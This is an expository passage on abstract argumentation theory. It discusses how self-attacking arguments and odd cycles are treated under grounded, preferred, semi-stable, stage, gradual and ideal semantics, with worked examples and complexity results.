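Baumann, Brewka and Ulbricht, in *Revisiting the Foundations of Abstract Argumentation*, defend a version of the second premise. They ask why t should have to counterattack s when s already attacks itself, and they compare s to a zombie that "is there but can do no harm". The comparison with Nixon helps their case. Someone who accepts that Nixon was a pacifist has to answer the opposing argument because that argument might be the right one to accept. But s could never be the right one to accept, because it will still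 attack itself however many arguments we add to the graph.

### The case against

The second premise gives good results in some stories and bad results in others with the same graph. Suppose s is witness A's statement that no witness in the trial can be believed. If we could believe A, A would be right, and we could not believe A. So we can't believe A.

In the first case, t is the claim that the suspect was at home, based on witness B's word. Since we can't believe A, A's warning is no reason to doubt B, and accepting t seems right. In the second case, t is the same claim, but based on A's word. Again s attacks itself and t, but the reason for dismissing s also removes the only support for t, so accepting t would mean relying on a witness we have just shown we can't believe.

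As with the liars and the witnesses, only whoever builds the graph can separate the two stories. One way is to add an argument r that A's word is unreliable because believing A leads to a contradiction. Since r doesn't rest on A's word, it doesn't attack itself. With r in the graph, Dung's semantics give the right answer in both stories. In the first, r attacks only s, and the grounded extension is {r, t}. In the second, r also attacks t, and the grounded extension is {r}.

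Another objection is that only part of s may be flawed. Suppose s concludes that neither A nor B is a reliable witness, using A's own testimony to support the claim about A and camera footage to support the claim about B. Only the part based on A's testimony makes s attack itself. The footage may still be sound evidence against B's testimony, but a reasoner who ignores s ignores the footage too.

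This objection has a good reply when a system builds the arguments step by step. The footage alone then forms a separate argument that attacks B's testimony but not itself, so ignoring s loses nothing. The objection is stronger when someone draws the graph by hand and enters a whole speech as one argument.

The reply doesn't help with the elephant example. No proper part of s attacks k, because the attack needs both the claim that the elephant is pink and the claim about Robert. If we ignore s, k and m have no attackers left, so we would accept that the elephant is pink and that Robert is unreliable near pink elephants, but not the conclusion that follows from them. Pollock thinks that a reasoner who accepts some claims should also accept what they entail, and that the reasoner here should give up the claim that the elephant looks pink. Dung's semantics come close to this, since they leave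 k and m undecided. So a self-attacker should sometimes block the arguments it attacks.

### Deleting self-attackers in advance

Pollock reached this view after trying the simpler remedy. He wanted to remove self-attackers because they seemed to threaten all reasoning from fallible evidence. In the Smith and Jones example, let T stand for any claim, such as that Alaska exists. Smith's word supports "it is raining", which entails "it is raining or T is false". Jones's word supports "it is not raining". Those last two statements together entail that T is false, so a single disagreement about the weather produces an argument against any claim.

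This combined argument attacks itself, because its two halves conflict. But under Pollock's rules at the time, which work much like the grounded extension, it could still block the argument for T. In 1991 Pollock therefore ruled that such arguments are out from the start.

The elephant example showed that this wasn't enough, so Pollock added a rule he called indirect defeat. When an argument attacks one of its own steps, the parts that don't depend on that step jointly count against the step. What we know about Robert therefore counts against k. By 1994 Pollock had concluded that such repairs did not succeed and were increasingly ad hoc. He replaced them with his account based on the largest consistent ways of marking arguments defeated or undefeated. Every such marking defeats either Smith's argument or Jones's, and with it the combined argument, so T survives. No consistent marking covers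 k, m or s, so a reasoner accepts none of them.

Preferred semantics also handles the weather case without deleting anything. One preferred extension contains Smith's argument and the other contains Jones's. Both arguments attack the combined argument, so both extensions contain the argument for T, but the grounded extension does not.

Deleting self-attackers can also make the sceptical rule stop accepting an argument. Every admissible set remains admissible, because it contained no self-attackers and may now have fewer attackers to answer, but other sets can become admissible too. In the sole-witness example, the witness's self-attacking warning s attacks p, the witness's own report of rain, while p and the bystander's report q attack each other. With s in the graph, {q} is the only preferred extension. Without s, {p} is a preferred extension as well, so the sceptical rule no longer accepts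 q.

Even if we accept all these results, deleting self-attacking arguments doesn't go far enough. Suppose that a attacks b, b attacks c, and c attacks both a and t. None of these arguments attacks itself, so there is nothing to delete. But no admissible set contains a, b or c, and t is undecided for much the same reason as in the self-attack example. Doukas (2025), in *Towards Characterisations of Non-Admissible Semantics in Abstract Argumentation*, draws cycles of one, three and five arguments side by side, each attacking an outside argument, and regards none of these attacks as serious.

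We can't solve this by deleting every odd cycle as well. Baumann and colleagues point out that an outside argument can break a longer cycle, as e did in Young's example. Without e, we should ignore c's attack on t here, but if an unattacked e attacks b, then c is in and defeats t. An outside attacker can also defeat a self-attacker, but it can never make one acceptable. So a reasoner has to check the rest of the graph before discounting an attack from a longer odd cycle.

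Using the largest conflict-free sets, which already failed on Ralph's Sunday, is not enough either. This accepts t in the self-attack example, but it also allows the extension {t} when s attacks t and does not attack itself. Baumann and colleagues find this unsatisfactory. Their own proposal, weak admissibility, discounts attacks from odd cycles unless something breaks the cycle. Removing self-attackers from the graph does not change its results, so it also accepts that Robert's elephant is pink. Baroni and Giacomin call self-defeating arguments a "thorny problem" and offer CF2 as their solution.

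### How strong is a self-attacker?

A gradual semantics gives each argument a degree of acceptability between 0 and 1 instead of sorting arguments into extensions. Rejecting s then also requires deciding how weak it is and how much its attack counts. Beuselinck, Delobelle and Vesic, in *On Restricting the Impact of Self-Attacking Arguments in Gradual Semantics*, examine this choice through principles that a gradual semantics might satisfy.

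One of the most studied gradual semantics is the h-categorizer, which calculates degrees with this formula:

Deg(x) = 1 / (1 + the sum of the degrees of x's attackers)

An argument with no attackers gets 1. In the self-attack example, the degree d of s must satisfy d = 1/(1 + d), which gives d = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. The only attacker of t is s, so t gets the same degree, 1/(1 + d).

It may seem odd that s is as acceptable as the argument it attacks. But this follows from a principle called Equivalence, which requires arguments with equally strong attackers to have the same degree. Two other principles express the opposite view:

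- Self-Contradiction, from Bonzon and colleagues, requires every self-attacking argument to have a lower degree than every argument that doesn't attack itself.
- Strong Self-Contradiction, from Matt and Toni, requires an argument to have degree 0 if it attacks itself, and only then.

The self-attack example proves that no gradual semantics can satisfy both Equivalence and Self-Contradiction. The arguments s and t have the same attacker, so Equivalence requires them to be equally strong, but Self-Contradiction requires s to be weaker.

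Another drawback of Strong Self-Contradiction is that it rules out Resilience, the principle that no argument has degree 0. It also rules out the principle that an argument falls below full strength only if it has an attacker with a degree above 0, because s would have degree 0 and its only attacker would be itself.

Beuselinck and colleagues knew of only one earlier gradual semantics that satisfied either self-contradiction principle, Matt and Toni's. It scores an argument through a game in which a proponent chooses a set containing the argument and an opponent chooses any set to attack it. Beuselinck and colleagues propose an alternative called nsa, for "no self-attacks", which gives every self-attacker degree 0 and applies the h-categorizer formula to all other arguments. They prove that this is equivalent to deleting the self-attackers before applying the formula.

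Applying the three definitions to the self-attack example shows how differently they treat the attack on t:

| | h-categorizer | nsa | Matt and Toni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of s | 0.618 | 0 | 0 |
| Degree of t | 0.618 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Degree of t if s did not attack itself | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The h-categorizer slightly discounts the attack on t, and nsa discounts it completely. Matt and Toni's semantics doesn't discount it at all, even though it gives s the lowest possible degree. This is because their game penalises the proponent, but not the opponent, for choosing a set with an internal conflict. So a semantics can satisfy Strong Self-Contradiction and still count a self-attacking argument's attacks on other arguments at full strength.

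Beuselinck and colleagues checked the three semantics against 16 principles. The h-categorizer satisfies 12, nsa satisfies nine, and Matt and Toni's semantics satisfies eight, all of which nsa also satisfies. The h-categorizer isn't necessarily better than nsa, since each satisfies principles that the other violates, and no semantics could satisfy all the principles that either one does plus another. nsa is much faster than Matt and Toni's semantics. In tests on 2,160 random graphs, nsa took less than a second on average even for large graphs, while Matt and Toni's semantics consistently hit the 900-second limit on graphs with more than 15 arguments.

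But nsa has the same drawbacks as deletion. It gives full strength to the claim that Robert's elephant is pink, and it treats a cycle of length one differently from longer cycles. Under the h-categorizer, every argument in an isolated one-way cycle gets 0.618, whatever the cycle's length, so the report of rain gets about 0.43 and the bystander's report about 0.70 for any number of witnesses. Nsa gives the same figures for two or more witnesses, but with a single self-doubting witness the two reports tie at 0.618.

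## Semi-stable and stage semantics

A stable extension has to attack everything it leaves out, and a single isolated odd cycle makes that impossible. Semi-stable and stage semantics keep the stable extensions of a graph if it has any, and otherwise look for the closest substitute. Both measure closeness by range. The range of a set is the set together with everything it attacks:

range(S) = S ∪ S⁺

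These are the arguments on which someone who accepts S has reached a decision, since she accepts those in S and rejects those in S⁺. Full range means that nothing remains undecided, so a stable extension is a conflict-free set whose range is the whole graph:

S ∩ S⁺ = ∅ and range(S) = A

Such a set is also admissible. Any attacker of a member lies outside the set, and the set attacks everything outside it. It is complete as well, because it can't defend an argument that it attacks. To do so, it would have to attack its own member. So we could equally define a stable extension as an admissible set or a complete extension with full range. The choice starts to matter when we ask only for a range that is as large as possible:

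- A semi-stable extension is a complete extension S such that no complete extension T has range(S) ⊂ range(T).
- A stage extension is a conflict-free set S such that no conflict-free set T has range(S) ⊂ range(T).

If a conflict-free set gains members and stays conflict-free, its range grows too, because the original set did not attack the new members. The semi-stable extensions are therefore the preferred extensions with maximal range, and every stage extension is a maximal conflict-free set. Accepting every maximal conflict-free set gave a bad result for Ralph's Sunday, where these sets are {a, c} and {b}. Stage semantics rules out {b} because its range is {a, b}, while the range of {a, c} is the whole graph.

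Verheij (1996) introduced range, along with stage and semi-stable extensions, in *Two Approaches to Dialectical Argumentation*, calling the latter "admissible-stage extensions". Ten years later, Caminada independently developed semi-stable extensions and gave them their present name in *Semi-Stable Semantics*. He credits Verheij, whose paper had appeared at a small local conference and described extensions as pairs of sets, a format few others adopted.

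### Agreement with stable semantics

Suppose that a graph has a stable extension E.

1. The range of E is A, and no range can be larger. Since E is both conflict-free and complete, it is a stage extension and a semi-stable extension.
2. Let T be any stage or semi-stable extension. If its range were smaller than A, then E would have a larger one, and T would not qualify. So the range of T is A.
3. T is conflict-free and has full range, so T is stable.

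All three semantics therefore allow the same extensions whenever a stable extension exists. Caminada, Carnielli and Dunne, in a longer paper also called *Semi-Stable Semantics*, call this property backward compatibility. Preferred semantics lacks it because a graph with a stable extension can also have preferred extensions that are not stable.

Backward compatibility matters most to people who already use stable semantics for other purposes. In answer set programming, for instance, a programmer writes rules whose stable sets correspond to the solutions of a problem, so a problem with no solution should have no stable set. But a small mistake in the rules can also remove every stable set, and a programmer may then prefer an imperfect answer to none.

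Both semantics are also crash resistant. When two parts of a graph have no attacks between them, the range of a set is the union of its ranges in the two parts, so we can maximise the range in each part separately. An unrelated cycle of witnesses therefore can't stop Ralph from going fishing. Caminada and colleagues give the example of a medical system with two patients who have nothing in common, where a contradiction in one patient's record should not affect the other's diagnosis.

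### Cycles and self-attackers

Let a attack b, b attack c, and c attack a. The only admissible set is empty, so the empty set is the only semi-stable extension. The conflict-free sets are ∅, {a}, {b} and {c}, and the last three have these ranges:

- range({a}) = {a, b}
- range({b}) = {b, c}
- range({c}) = {a, c}

None of these contains another, so there are three stage extensions, each containing one argument. The credulous rule accepts all three arguments and the sceptical rule accepts none, as with the two arguments about Nixon.

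In the self-attack example, s attacks itself and t. The only admissible set is again the empty set, so semi-stable semantics leaves t undecided. The conflict-free sets are ∅ and {t}, and {t} has the larger range, so stage semantics accepts t.

In the witness example, a, b and c form a cycle of three, c also attacks p, and p and q attack each other. The only preferred extension is {q}, so it is also the only semi-stable one. Combining one of a, b and c with p or q gives five conflict-free sets, since c attacks p and cannot be combined with it. All five are stage extensions because each contains or attacks p, q and two of the three arguments in the cycle. Two of them contain p and three contain q.

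| | Semi-stable extensions | Stage extensions |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle of three | ∅ | {a}, {b}, {c} |
| Self-attack example | ∅ | {t} |
| Three witnesses | {q} | {a, p}, {a, q}, {b, p}, {b, q}, {c, q} |
| Four witnesses | {a, c, p}, {a, c, q}, {b, d, q} | the same three |

The graph for four witnesses has stable extensions, so its semi-stable and stage extensions are the same as its stable ones. Semi-stable semantics therefore repeats the result that Baroni and Giacomin found counterintuitive, accepting q sceptically with three witnesses but not with four. Stage semantics accepts nothing sceptically in either case. It also gives a tie for a single witness who denies their own reliability, with stage extensions {p} and {q}.

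Caminada, in *An Algorithm for Stage Semantics*, counts this equal treatment of odd and even cycles as an advantage. In his example, a, b and c form a cycle of three, each of them attacks d, and d attacks e. The only semi-stable extension is empty. The stage extensions are {a, e}, {b, e} and {c, e}, so e is in all of them. Arisaka and Dauphin's board meeting example has the same graph, with e as the argument about revenue. Stage semantics accepts e, as they do, but without merging the three directors' arguments.

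But the length of a cycle can still matter. Suppose only one member of the cycle, c, attacks an outside argument t. The stage extensions are then {a, t}, {b, t} and {c}, so the sceptical rule doesn't accept t, although it did when the only attacker was a self-attacker. The results differ because a stage extension can contain c but can't contain a self-attacker. Someone who thinks neither attack is serious will find stage semantics too cautious about the longer cycle.

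Under stage semantics, a self-attacker's attacks have no effect. No conflict-free set contains it, so its attacks create no conflict within a set and add nothing to any range. Ignoring these attacks has the same drawback as deleting self-attackers, since it again leads to the conclusion that Robert's elephant is pink. Attacks on a self-attacker do have an effect, however, because they enlarge the attacking set's range. Both failures below come from this asymmetry.

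### The intuitions behind them

Verheij was interested in argumentation as a process. At any stage of a discussion, the participants have taken only some arguments into account. An argument's status can change from one stage to the next, as happened with Ralph's argument for fishing. An accepted argument needs a defence only against the arguments considered so far. A stage extension is a position that takes as many arguments into account as possible. In a cycle of three, the participants can take any two arguments into account but not all three.

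Caminada describes the same idea without the discussion. A conflict-free set is a stable extension of the part of the graph that forms its range, because it attacks everything else in that part. A stage extension is therefore a stable extension of a maximal part of the graph that has one. He compares this to the common practice of taking the maximal consistent parts of contradictory information and reasoning from each with ordinary logic. Semi-stable semantics, he suggests, is like the alternative, which is to change the logic so that the information as a whole has an interpretation. It keeps every argument and attack, but adds the label "undecided" to the two that stable semantics uses. A semi-stable labelling is a complete labelling with as few undecided arguments as possible.

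Semi-stable and stage semantics differ in how they let a reasoner treat an attack she cannot answer. Under semi-stable semantics, if she cannot reject the attacker, she must leave its target undecided. Under stage semantics, she may set the attacker aside and accept the target, as long as she could not have decided more by choosing differently.

Dvořák and Gaggl (2014), in *Stage Semantics and the SCC-recursive Schema for Argumentation Semantics*, describe a setting where the stage view is natural. If the arguments are options and an attack means only that two options exclude each other, it makes sense to pick a largest compatible collection, because an option needs no defence against the ones we didn't pick. This fits Pollock's remark that an arbitrary choice between equally good picnic sites is fine. The stage view is much less persuasive when the arguments concern what is true. If someone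 credibly calls a witness unreliable, for example, ignoring the accusation does not make the witness reliable.

### An unattacked argument that drops out

In his paper on stage semantics, Caminada asked what advantage admissibility has over this simpler approach. He and his colleagues gave two answers in a later paper.

The first is a graph with three arguments, in which a attacks b, b attacks c, and c attacks itself. Nothing attacks a. Every semantics in Dung's family that yields an extension here accepts a and rejects b, and so does semi-stable semantics. The conflict-free sets are ∅, {a} and {b}, with these ranges:

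- range(∅) = ∅
- range({a}) = {a, b}
- range({b}) = {b, c}

The ranges of {a} and {b} each contain an argument that the other lacks, so both sets are stage extensions. The extension {b} leaves out a, even though a is unattacked and attacks b. As a result, a is no longer accepted under the sceptical rule.

In Verheij's terms, the reasoner who accepts b has not taken a into account, but she does reach a decision about c, since b defeats it. However, no reasoner could have accepted c, because it attacks itself, and whether c has an attacker is irrelevant to the reasons for accepting a. Dvořák and Gaggl discuss the same graph with an extra attack from c on b, which does not change the stage extensions.

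Stage semantics therefore lacks directionality, which requires the verdict on a group of arguments to depend only on the arguments within it when no outside argument attacks the group. Here {a} is such a group. Alone, a belongs to every stage extension, but adding b and c creates a stage extension without it. The failure is partial, because although not every stage extension contains the grounded extension, as every semi-stable extension does, at least one always does in a finite graph.

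### Conclusions that cannot all be true

The other objection concerns what the accepted arguments say. Caminada and colleagues present it in symbols, but a boat that holds only one person works as well:

- A: Ann is in the boat, because Smith says so.
- B: Ben is in the boat, because Jones says so.
- C: Ben is not in the boat, because Ann is (by A) and it holds only one.
- D: Ann is not in the boat, because Ben is (by B) and it holds only one.
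- E: The boat holds only one person.

C attacks B, and also D because D relies on B. D attacks A, and also C because C relies on A. Nothing attacks E. A and B do not attack each other, so {A, B, E} is conflict-free even though its three conclusions are inconsistent. The set is not admissible, because only C or D could defend it, and each of them attacks one of its members.

Stage semantics also rejects {A, B, E} in the original graph, because the set attacks nothing, while the range of {A, C, E} is the whole graph. Suppose we add two self-attackers, F and G, where A attacks F and B attacks G. The range of {A, B, E} becomes {A, B, E, F, G}. No conflict-free set has a range that strictly contains this one, since only A and B together attack both F and G, and neither C nor D can join them. So {A, B, E} is now a stage extension, even though it puts two people in a boat that holds one.

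Admissible sets never have inconsistent conclusions under the rules for building arguments that Caminada and colleagues assume. If some accepted conclusions were inconsistent, all but one of them would together yield an argument against the remaining one. An admissible set would have to attack that argument, and would therefore attack part of itself. This seems to me a strong reason to prefer semi-stable semantics when a system builds arguments from rules. The reason doesn't apply where arguments have no conclusions that could contradict one another, as when they stand for options. Caminada and colleagues also accept that stage extensions work well in Verheij's system, which has no notion of logical consistency.

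### A tie that a self-attacker breaks

Semi-stable semantics avoids both problems, but it shares the next one with stage and stable semantics. In the added-argument example, a and b attack each other, b also attacks c, and c attacks itself. Without c, the graph is the Nixon diamond, and {a} and {b} are both stable. With c, the two sets have different ranges:

- range({a}) = {a, b}
- range({b}) = {a, b, c}

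Only {b} is stable. By the proof of agreement, {b} is also the only semi-stable and the only stage extension.

| | a and b alone | With c added |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | ∅ | ∅ |
| Preferred | {a}, {b} | {a}, {b} |
| Stable | {a}, {b} | {b} |
| Semi-stable | {a}, {b} | {b} |
| Stage | {a}, {b} | {b} |

Adding c turns a tie between a and b into a win for b, even though no argument outside {a, b} attacks either of them. Semi-stable semantics therefore also lacks directionality.

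For example, let a be the argument that Nixon was a pacifist and b the argument that he was not. A third person then says that Nixon was a pacifist and that nobody should trust anything they say. An argument that relies on both statements attacks itself, and b attacks it because their conclusions conflict. (It also attacks b, but this doesn't affect the result.) All three semantics now conclude that Nixon was not a pacifist. Adding a worthless argument for one side has made that side lose, and a debater who understood this could exploit it.

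Verheij gives a reason to welcome some results of this kind when he discusses the earlier graph, in which x and y attack each other and y also breaks a cycle of three. Semi-stable semantics allows {y, b} but not {x}, which leaves the cycle undecided. He calls an extension like {y, b} "better informed" because it takes more arguments into account.

This defence has some appeal when the extra arguments might have been acceptable, but it seems weak in the added-argument example. We already knew that nobody could accept c, so we learn nothing new from b's attack on it, and being able to answer a bad argument is poor evidence about Nixon anyway.

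A better defence comes from how stable semantics is used to solve problems. Every stable extension has to attack c, and only b can attack it, so c acts as a requirement that b be accepted. That makes {b} the right answer if a programmer put c in the graph for this purpose, but only an accidental one if c is something a person said in a dispute. Any semantics that agrees with stable semantics wherever a stable extension exists must give {b}, so no semantics can keep this backward compatibility and also preserve the tie.

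If we add an unrelated self-attacker, the graph has no stable extension, but semi-stable and stage semantics still choose b. The tie returns if we add a self-attacker that a attacks but b does not. Each side then defeats an argument that the other does not, so neither range contains the other. Adding more self-attackers for b to defeat would not break the tie again, because ranges are compared by containment, not size.

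Dvořák and Gaggl's variant, stage2, applies stage semantics to one strongly connected component at a time. It keeps the tie here and accepts the unattacked argument in the earlier example. Caminada's *Comparing Two Unique Extension Semantics for Formal Argumentation* defines eager semantics, which builds a single extension from what the semi-stable extensions have in common.

### When extensions exist

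A finite graph always has a semi-stable extension and a stage extension. Its complete extensions and conflict-free sets are finite in number, and neither collection is empty, so at least one of each must have a maximal range.

Infinite graphs are less reliable. They are not just a curiosity, since a system that builds arguments from classical logic can produce infinitely many. Caminada and Verheij, in *On the Existence of Semi-Stable Extensions*, give an example with three infinite series of arguments, s₁, s₂, … and b₁, b₂, … and c₁, c₂, …:

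- Each s attacks itself.
- Each b attacks every s with the same or a lower number, and every b with a lower number.
- Each b and the c with the same number attack each other.

An admissible set can contain at most one b, because any two of them conflict. If it contains b₅, it can also contain every c except c₅, and these c's defend b₅ against the later b's. The range of this set includes all the b's and c's, but only the first five s's. The corresponding set with b₆ also has s₆ in its range, the one with b₇ adds s₇, and so on. For every admissible set there is another with a larger range, so there is no semi-stable extension.

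Preferred extensions don't have this problem. If each admissible set in a sequence contains the one before, their union is also admissible, and Zorn's lemma then guarantees a maximal set. But sets with ever larger ranges need not contain one another. For example, the set with b₅ and the set with b₆ conflict, so their union isn't admissible. Caminada and Verheij prove that a graph with no semi-stable extension has an infinite sequence of preferred extensions with ever larger ranges. A graph with finitely many preferred extensions therefore always has a semi-stable extension.

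They also conjectured that a semi-stable extension exists whenever each argument has only finitely many attackers, and in 2010 they considered this one of the main open technical questions in the field. The conjecture is true. Its short proof starts with a collection of admissible labellings in which one of any two labellings decides every argument that the other decides.

1. Write down the conditions for a labelling that decides everything any of them decides. Accepted arguments must have only rejected attackers, and rejected arguments must have at least one accepted attacker.
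2. Because each argument has finitely many attackers, each condition can be a finite formula.
3. Any finite number of these formulas hold together in some labelling from the collection. By the compactness theorem of logic, all of them can then hold together.
4. So every such collection has an upper bound, and Zorn's lemma supplies an admissible labelling with maximal range.

The same proof works for stage extensions if accepted arguments need only have no accepted attackers.

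Without the limit on attackers, either kind of extension can exist without the other. Verheij's example is the earlier infinite graph, where each argument attacks all those with smaller numbers. A conflict-free set contains at most one argument, and a higher number always gives a larger range, so there is no stage extension. The empty set is the only admissible set, so it is semi-stable. *On the Existence of Characterization Logics and Fundamental Properties of Argumentation Semantics* (2020) gives an example with a stage extension but no semi-stable one.

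### How hard they are to compute

A computer can quickly check that a set is stable by looking for conflicts inside the set and confirming that it attacks everything outside. To check that a set is semi-stable, the computer also has to confirm that no admissible set has a larger range, and there may be exponentially many candidates. Caminada and colleagues prove that this check is coNP-complete, so no algorithm can do it quickly on every graph if P ≠ NP, as is widely believed.

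Deciding whether an argument is acceptable is harder still. *Paracoherent Answer Set Semantics meets Argumentation Frameworks* (2019) sets the results side by side:

| | Stable | Semi-stable and stage |
|---|---|---|
| Credulous acceptance | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Sceptical acceptance | coNP-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete |

An algorithm can decide credulous acceptance under stable semantics by guessing an extension that contains the argument, and the guess is easy to verify. Semi-stable and stage semantics also require checking that no other candidate set has a larger range, which is hard even when the guess is correct. Σ₂ᵖ and Π₂ᵖ are the complexity classes for problems with this additional hard check.

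Dvořák and Woltran (2009) prove in *Complexity of Semi-Stable and Stage Semantics in Argumentation Frameworks* that the extra layer is unavoidable in general. Their proof turns a known hard problem into a graph. Given a logical formula whose variables are split into two groups, Y and Z, the problem is to decide whether, for every setting of the variables in Y, some setting of those in Z makes the formula true.

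1. Each variable becomes two arguments that attack each other, one for "true" and one for "false".
2. Each clause of the formula becomes an argument that attacks a special argument t. The settings that satisfy a clause attack it, so t is defended only if the whole formula is true.
3. Each of the two arguments for a variable in Y also attacks a self-attacker of its own. Different settings of Y therefore have ranges that do not contain each other, and every setting appears in some extension.
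4. The argument t and a rival attack each other, and t also attacks a self-attacker. This is the added-argument example, and it makes every extension include t if the setting of Y allows it.

So t belongs to every semi-stable extension, and to every stage extension, exactly when the answer to the original problem is yes. Self-attacking arguments, which distort verdicts in small examples, also make the general problem hard.

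These are worst cases, and practical methods exist. The programs in *Improved Answer-Set Programming Encodings for Abstract Argumentation* (2015) guess an admissible set, or a conflict-free one for stage semantics, and compute its range. If the set is stable, they stop. Otherwise, they search for a set with a larger range.

Caminada's algorithm for stage semantics starts by labelling every argument "in". It then repeatedly picks an "in" argument that conflicts with another "in" argument and relabels it "out". If that argument, or one it attacks, is now "out" but has no attacker labelled "in", the algorithm relabels it "undecided". In a cycle of three, relabelling a and then c leaves b in, c out and a undecided, which gives the stage extension {b}. Undecided arguments stay undecided for the rest of a run, so the algorithm can abandon the run once its undecided arguments include all those of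 a finished labelling and at least one more.

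## Ideal semantics

Semi-stable and stage semantics can allow several extensions, so a reasoner who needs one answer still has to combine them somehow. The grounded extension is always unique, but it is empty in most of the examples with cycles. Dung, Mancarella and Toni (2007), in *Computing ideal sceptical argumentation*, proposed something in between. They call a set S ideal if it is admissible and lies inside every preferred extension:

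S is admissible, and S ⊆ E for every preferred extension E

The ideal extension is the largest ideal set. Baroni and colleagues trace the idea to a 1993 semantics for logic programs. Caminada (2010), in *A Labelling Approach for Ideal and Stage Semantics*, notes that he does not use the word "ideal" as a value judgement.

*Notes taken from ‘Computing ideal sceptical argumentation’* (2007), a reader's summary of an earlier version of the paper, lists some intended uses. Jurors may hold different defensible positions, but a guilty verdict should not depend on whose position we pick. Similarly, someone with several competing plans may want to give away a resource only if no plan needs it.

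### Agreement without a shared reason

The sceptical rule already accepts whatever the preferred extensions have in common. The difficulty is that these arguments may be unable to defend themselves. Consider again the graph in which a and b attack each other, both attack c, and c attacks d, now with some content filled in:

- a: Tom was in Paris last night, because Smith saw him there.
- b: Tom was in Rome last night, because Jones saw him there.
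- c: Tom was at home in London, where he spends his evenings unless someone sees him elsewhere.
- d: Tom's flat was empty, because he lives alone and nothing suggests that he was in.

The arguments c and d hold only by default, so they do not attack their attackers. As before, the preferred extensions are {a, d} and {b, d}, which share only d. But {d} is not admissible, because it does not defend d against c. The ideal extension is therefore empty.

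Under the sceptical rule, a reasoner concludes that the flat was empty but can't explain what is wrong with c, since she accepts neither sighting. Baroni and Giacomin would still accept d, because c is defeated whichever sighting is right. That is convincing if one of them must be right, but Smith and Jones may both be mistaken, and then Tom may well have been at home. Ideal semantics allows for this by accepting d only if it also accepts an argument against c. The drawback is that it leaves d undecided even when we know that one of the two witnesses is right.

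### Why there is exactly one ideal extension

The empty set is always ideal, so every graph has at least one ideal set. Now take the union of all of them.

1. Every graph has a preferred extension, and all the ideal sets lie inside it. Since it is conflict-free, so is their union.
2. If an argument attacks a member of the union, the ideal set that this member came from attacks it in return. So the union is admissible.
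3. Every ideal set lies inside every preferred extension, so the union does too.

The union is therefore ideal, and no ideal set can be larger.

The ideal extension is also complete. If it defends an argument x, then so does every preferred extension, since each one contains it. Preferred extensions contain everything they defend, so x belongs to all of them. By the Fundamental Lemma, adding x to the ideal extension would give another admissible set, so the ideal extension must already contain x. The grounded extension lies inside every complete extension, which gives:

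grounded ⊆ ideal ⊆ sceptically accepted under preferred semantics

Tom's case shows the gap on the right. To see the gap on the left, suppose a and b attack each other, and b also attacks itself. Here a might be a bystander's report of rain, and b an argument from someone who says it was dry and that nothing they say can be trusted. Both arguments have attackers, so the grounded extension is empty. But {a} is admissible and no admissible set contains b, so {a} is the only preferred extension and also the ideal one.

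### What an argument needs

We can also recognise an ideal set without finding the preferred extensions. An admissible set S is ideal exactly when no admissible set contains an attacker of S. Dunne (2008) gives a short proof in *The Computational Complexity of Ideal Semantics*.

1. Suppose that an admissible set contains an attacker of S. That set grows into some preferred extension, which can't also contain S without a conflict. So S is not ideal.
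2. Suppose instead that no admissible set contains an attacker of S, and let E be any preferred extension. E can't attack S. If S attacked E, then E would have to attack S in reply, which we have just ruled out. So S and E together form an admissible set. Since E is already as large as possible, it contains S.

Dunne derives a test for single arguments from this. The ideal extension contains x exactly when two conditions hold:

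- No admissible set contains an attacker of x.
- The ideal extension attacks every attacker of x.

In the example with the self-attacker b, the argument a passes because no admissible set contains b and a attacks b. In Tom's case, no admissible set contains c either, but d fails because the ideal extension includes neither sighting and so does not attack c. In the example where s attacks itself and t, the argument t fails for a similar reason, because no admissible set contains s but nothing in the ideal extension attacks it.

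Dung and colleagues turn the test into a dispute. A proponent puts forward an argument, an opponent may raise any attack on it, and the proponent has to answer each attack with another argument. The proponent has an admissible defence if she can keep this up, forever if necessary, without using an argument that the opponent has also used. Ideal acceptance also requires that no argument the opponent used has an admissible defence. Someone defending the Quaker argument about Nixon can answer the Republican argument forever, but someone defending the Republican argument can do the same in reply, so neither argument is ideally accepted.

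### A meeting that waters down its verdict

Caminada explains ideal semantics as a way of combining the opinions of people in a meeting, each of whom holds one preferred labelling. They label an argument "in" or "out" if everyone agrees on that label, and "undecided" otherwise. To make sure they can defend the result, they then relabel as "undecided" any "in" argument with an attacker that is not "out", and any "out" argument with no attacker that is "in". They repeat this until nothing needs changing.

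In Tom's case, one person believes Smith and the other believes Jones. Both reject c and accept d, so their first draft has c out, d in, and the sightings undecided. But c can be out only if one of its attackers is in, so c becomes undecided. That leaves d with an undecided attacker, so d becomes undecided too.

Nobody at the meeting ends up committed to the opposite of what they believe; at worst, someone has to abstain on a point they would have decided. The ideal labelling is the largest admissible labelling that never labels an argument "in" where another admissible labelling labels it "out", or the reverse.

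### Cycles, self-attackers and the witnesses

Caminada defines the eager extension in the same way as the ideal one, but as the largest admissible set inside every semi-stable extension. (Semi-stable extensions are the preferred extensions that leave as little undecided as possible.) The table shows what each approach accepts:

| | Grounded | Ideal | Eager | Sceptical preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
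| a and b attack each other | ∅ | ∅ | ∅ | ∅ |
| The same, and b attacks itself | ∅ | {a} | {a} | {a} |
| Tom's flat | ∅ | ∅ | ∅ | {d} |
| Cycle of three | ∅ | ∅ | ∅ | ∅ |
| Self-attack example | ∅ | ∅ | ∅ | ∅ |
| Three witnesses | ∅ | {q} | {q} | {q} |
| Four witnesses | ∅ | ∅ | ∅ | ∅ |
| Added-argument example | ∅ | ∅ | {b} | ∅ |

Ideal semantics removes the need to choose between rival extensions. When two arguments attack each other, preferred semantics allows either one, while the ideal extension contains neither. The grounded extension also avoids the choice, but it leaves an argument *a* undecided when *a*'s only attacker, *b*, attacks itself and is attacked by *a*. Ideal semantics can accept *a* in this case because no defensible set of arguments includes *b*.

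Ideal semantics doesn't help with odd cycles or self-attackers that block other arguments. If the only admissible set in a graph is empty, the ideal extension is empty too, so the members of a three-cycle are still undecided and s still blocks t. Starting from a different set of extensions wouldn't help. The only stage extension in the self-attack example is {t}, but the largest admissible set inside it is still empty. We would have to give up admissibility to accept t.

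The witness example also gives the same results as before. With three witnesses, no admissible set contains A's report of rain, p. Only p attacks the bystander's report q, and q attacks p back, so q passes Dunne's test. With four witnesses, some admissible set does contain p, so q fails the test and the ideal extension is empty. The objection that preferred semantics makes the verdict depend on the number of witnesses therefore applies to ideal semantics too.

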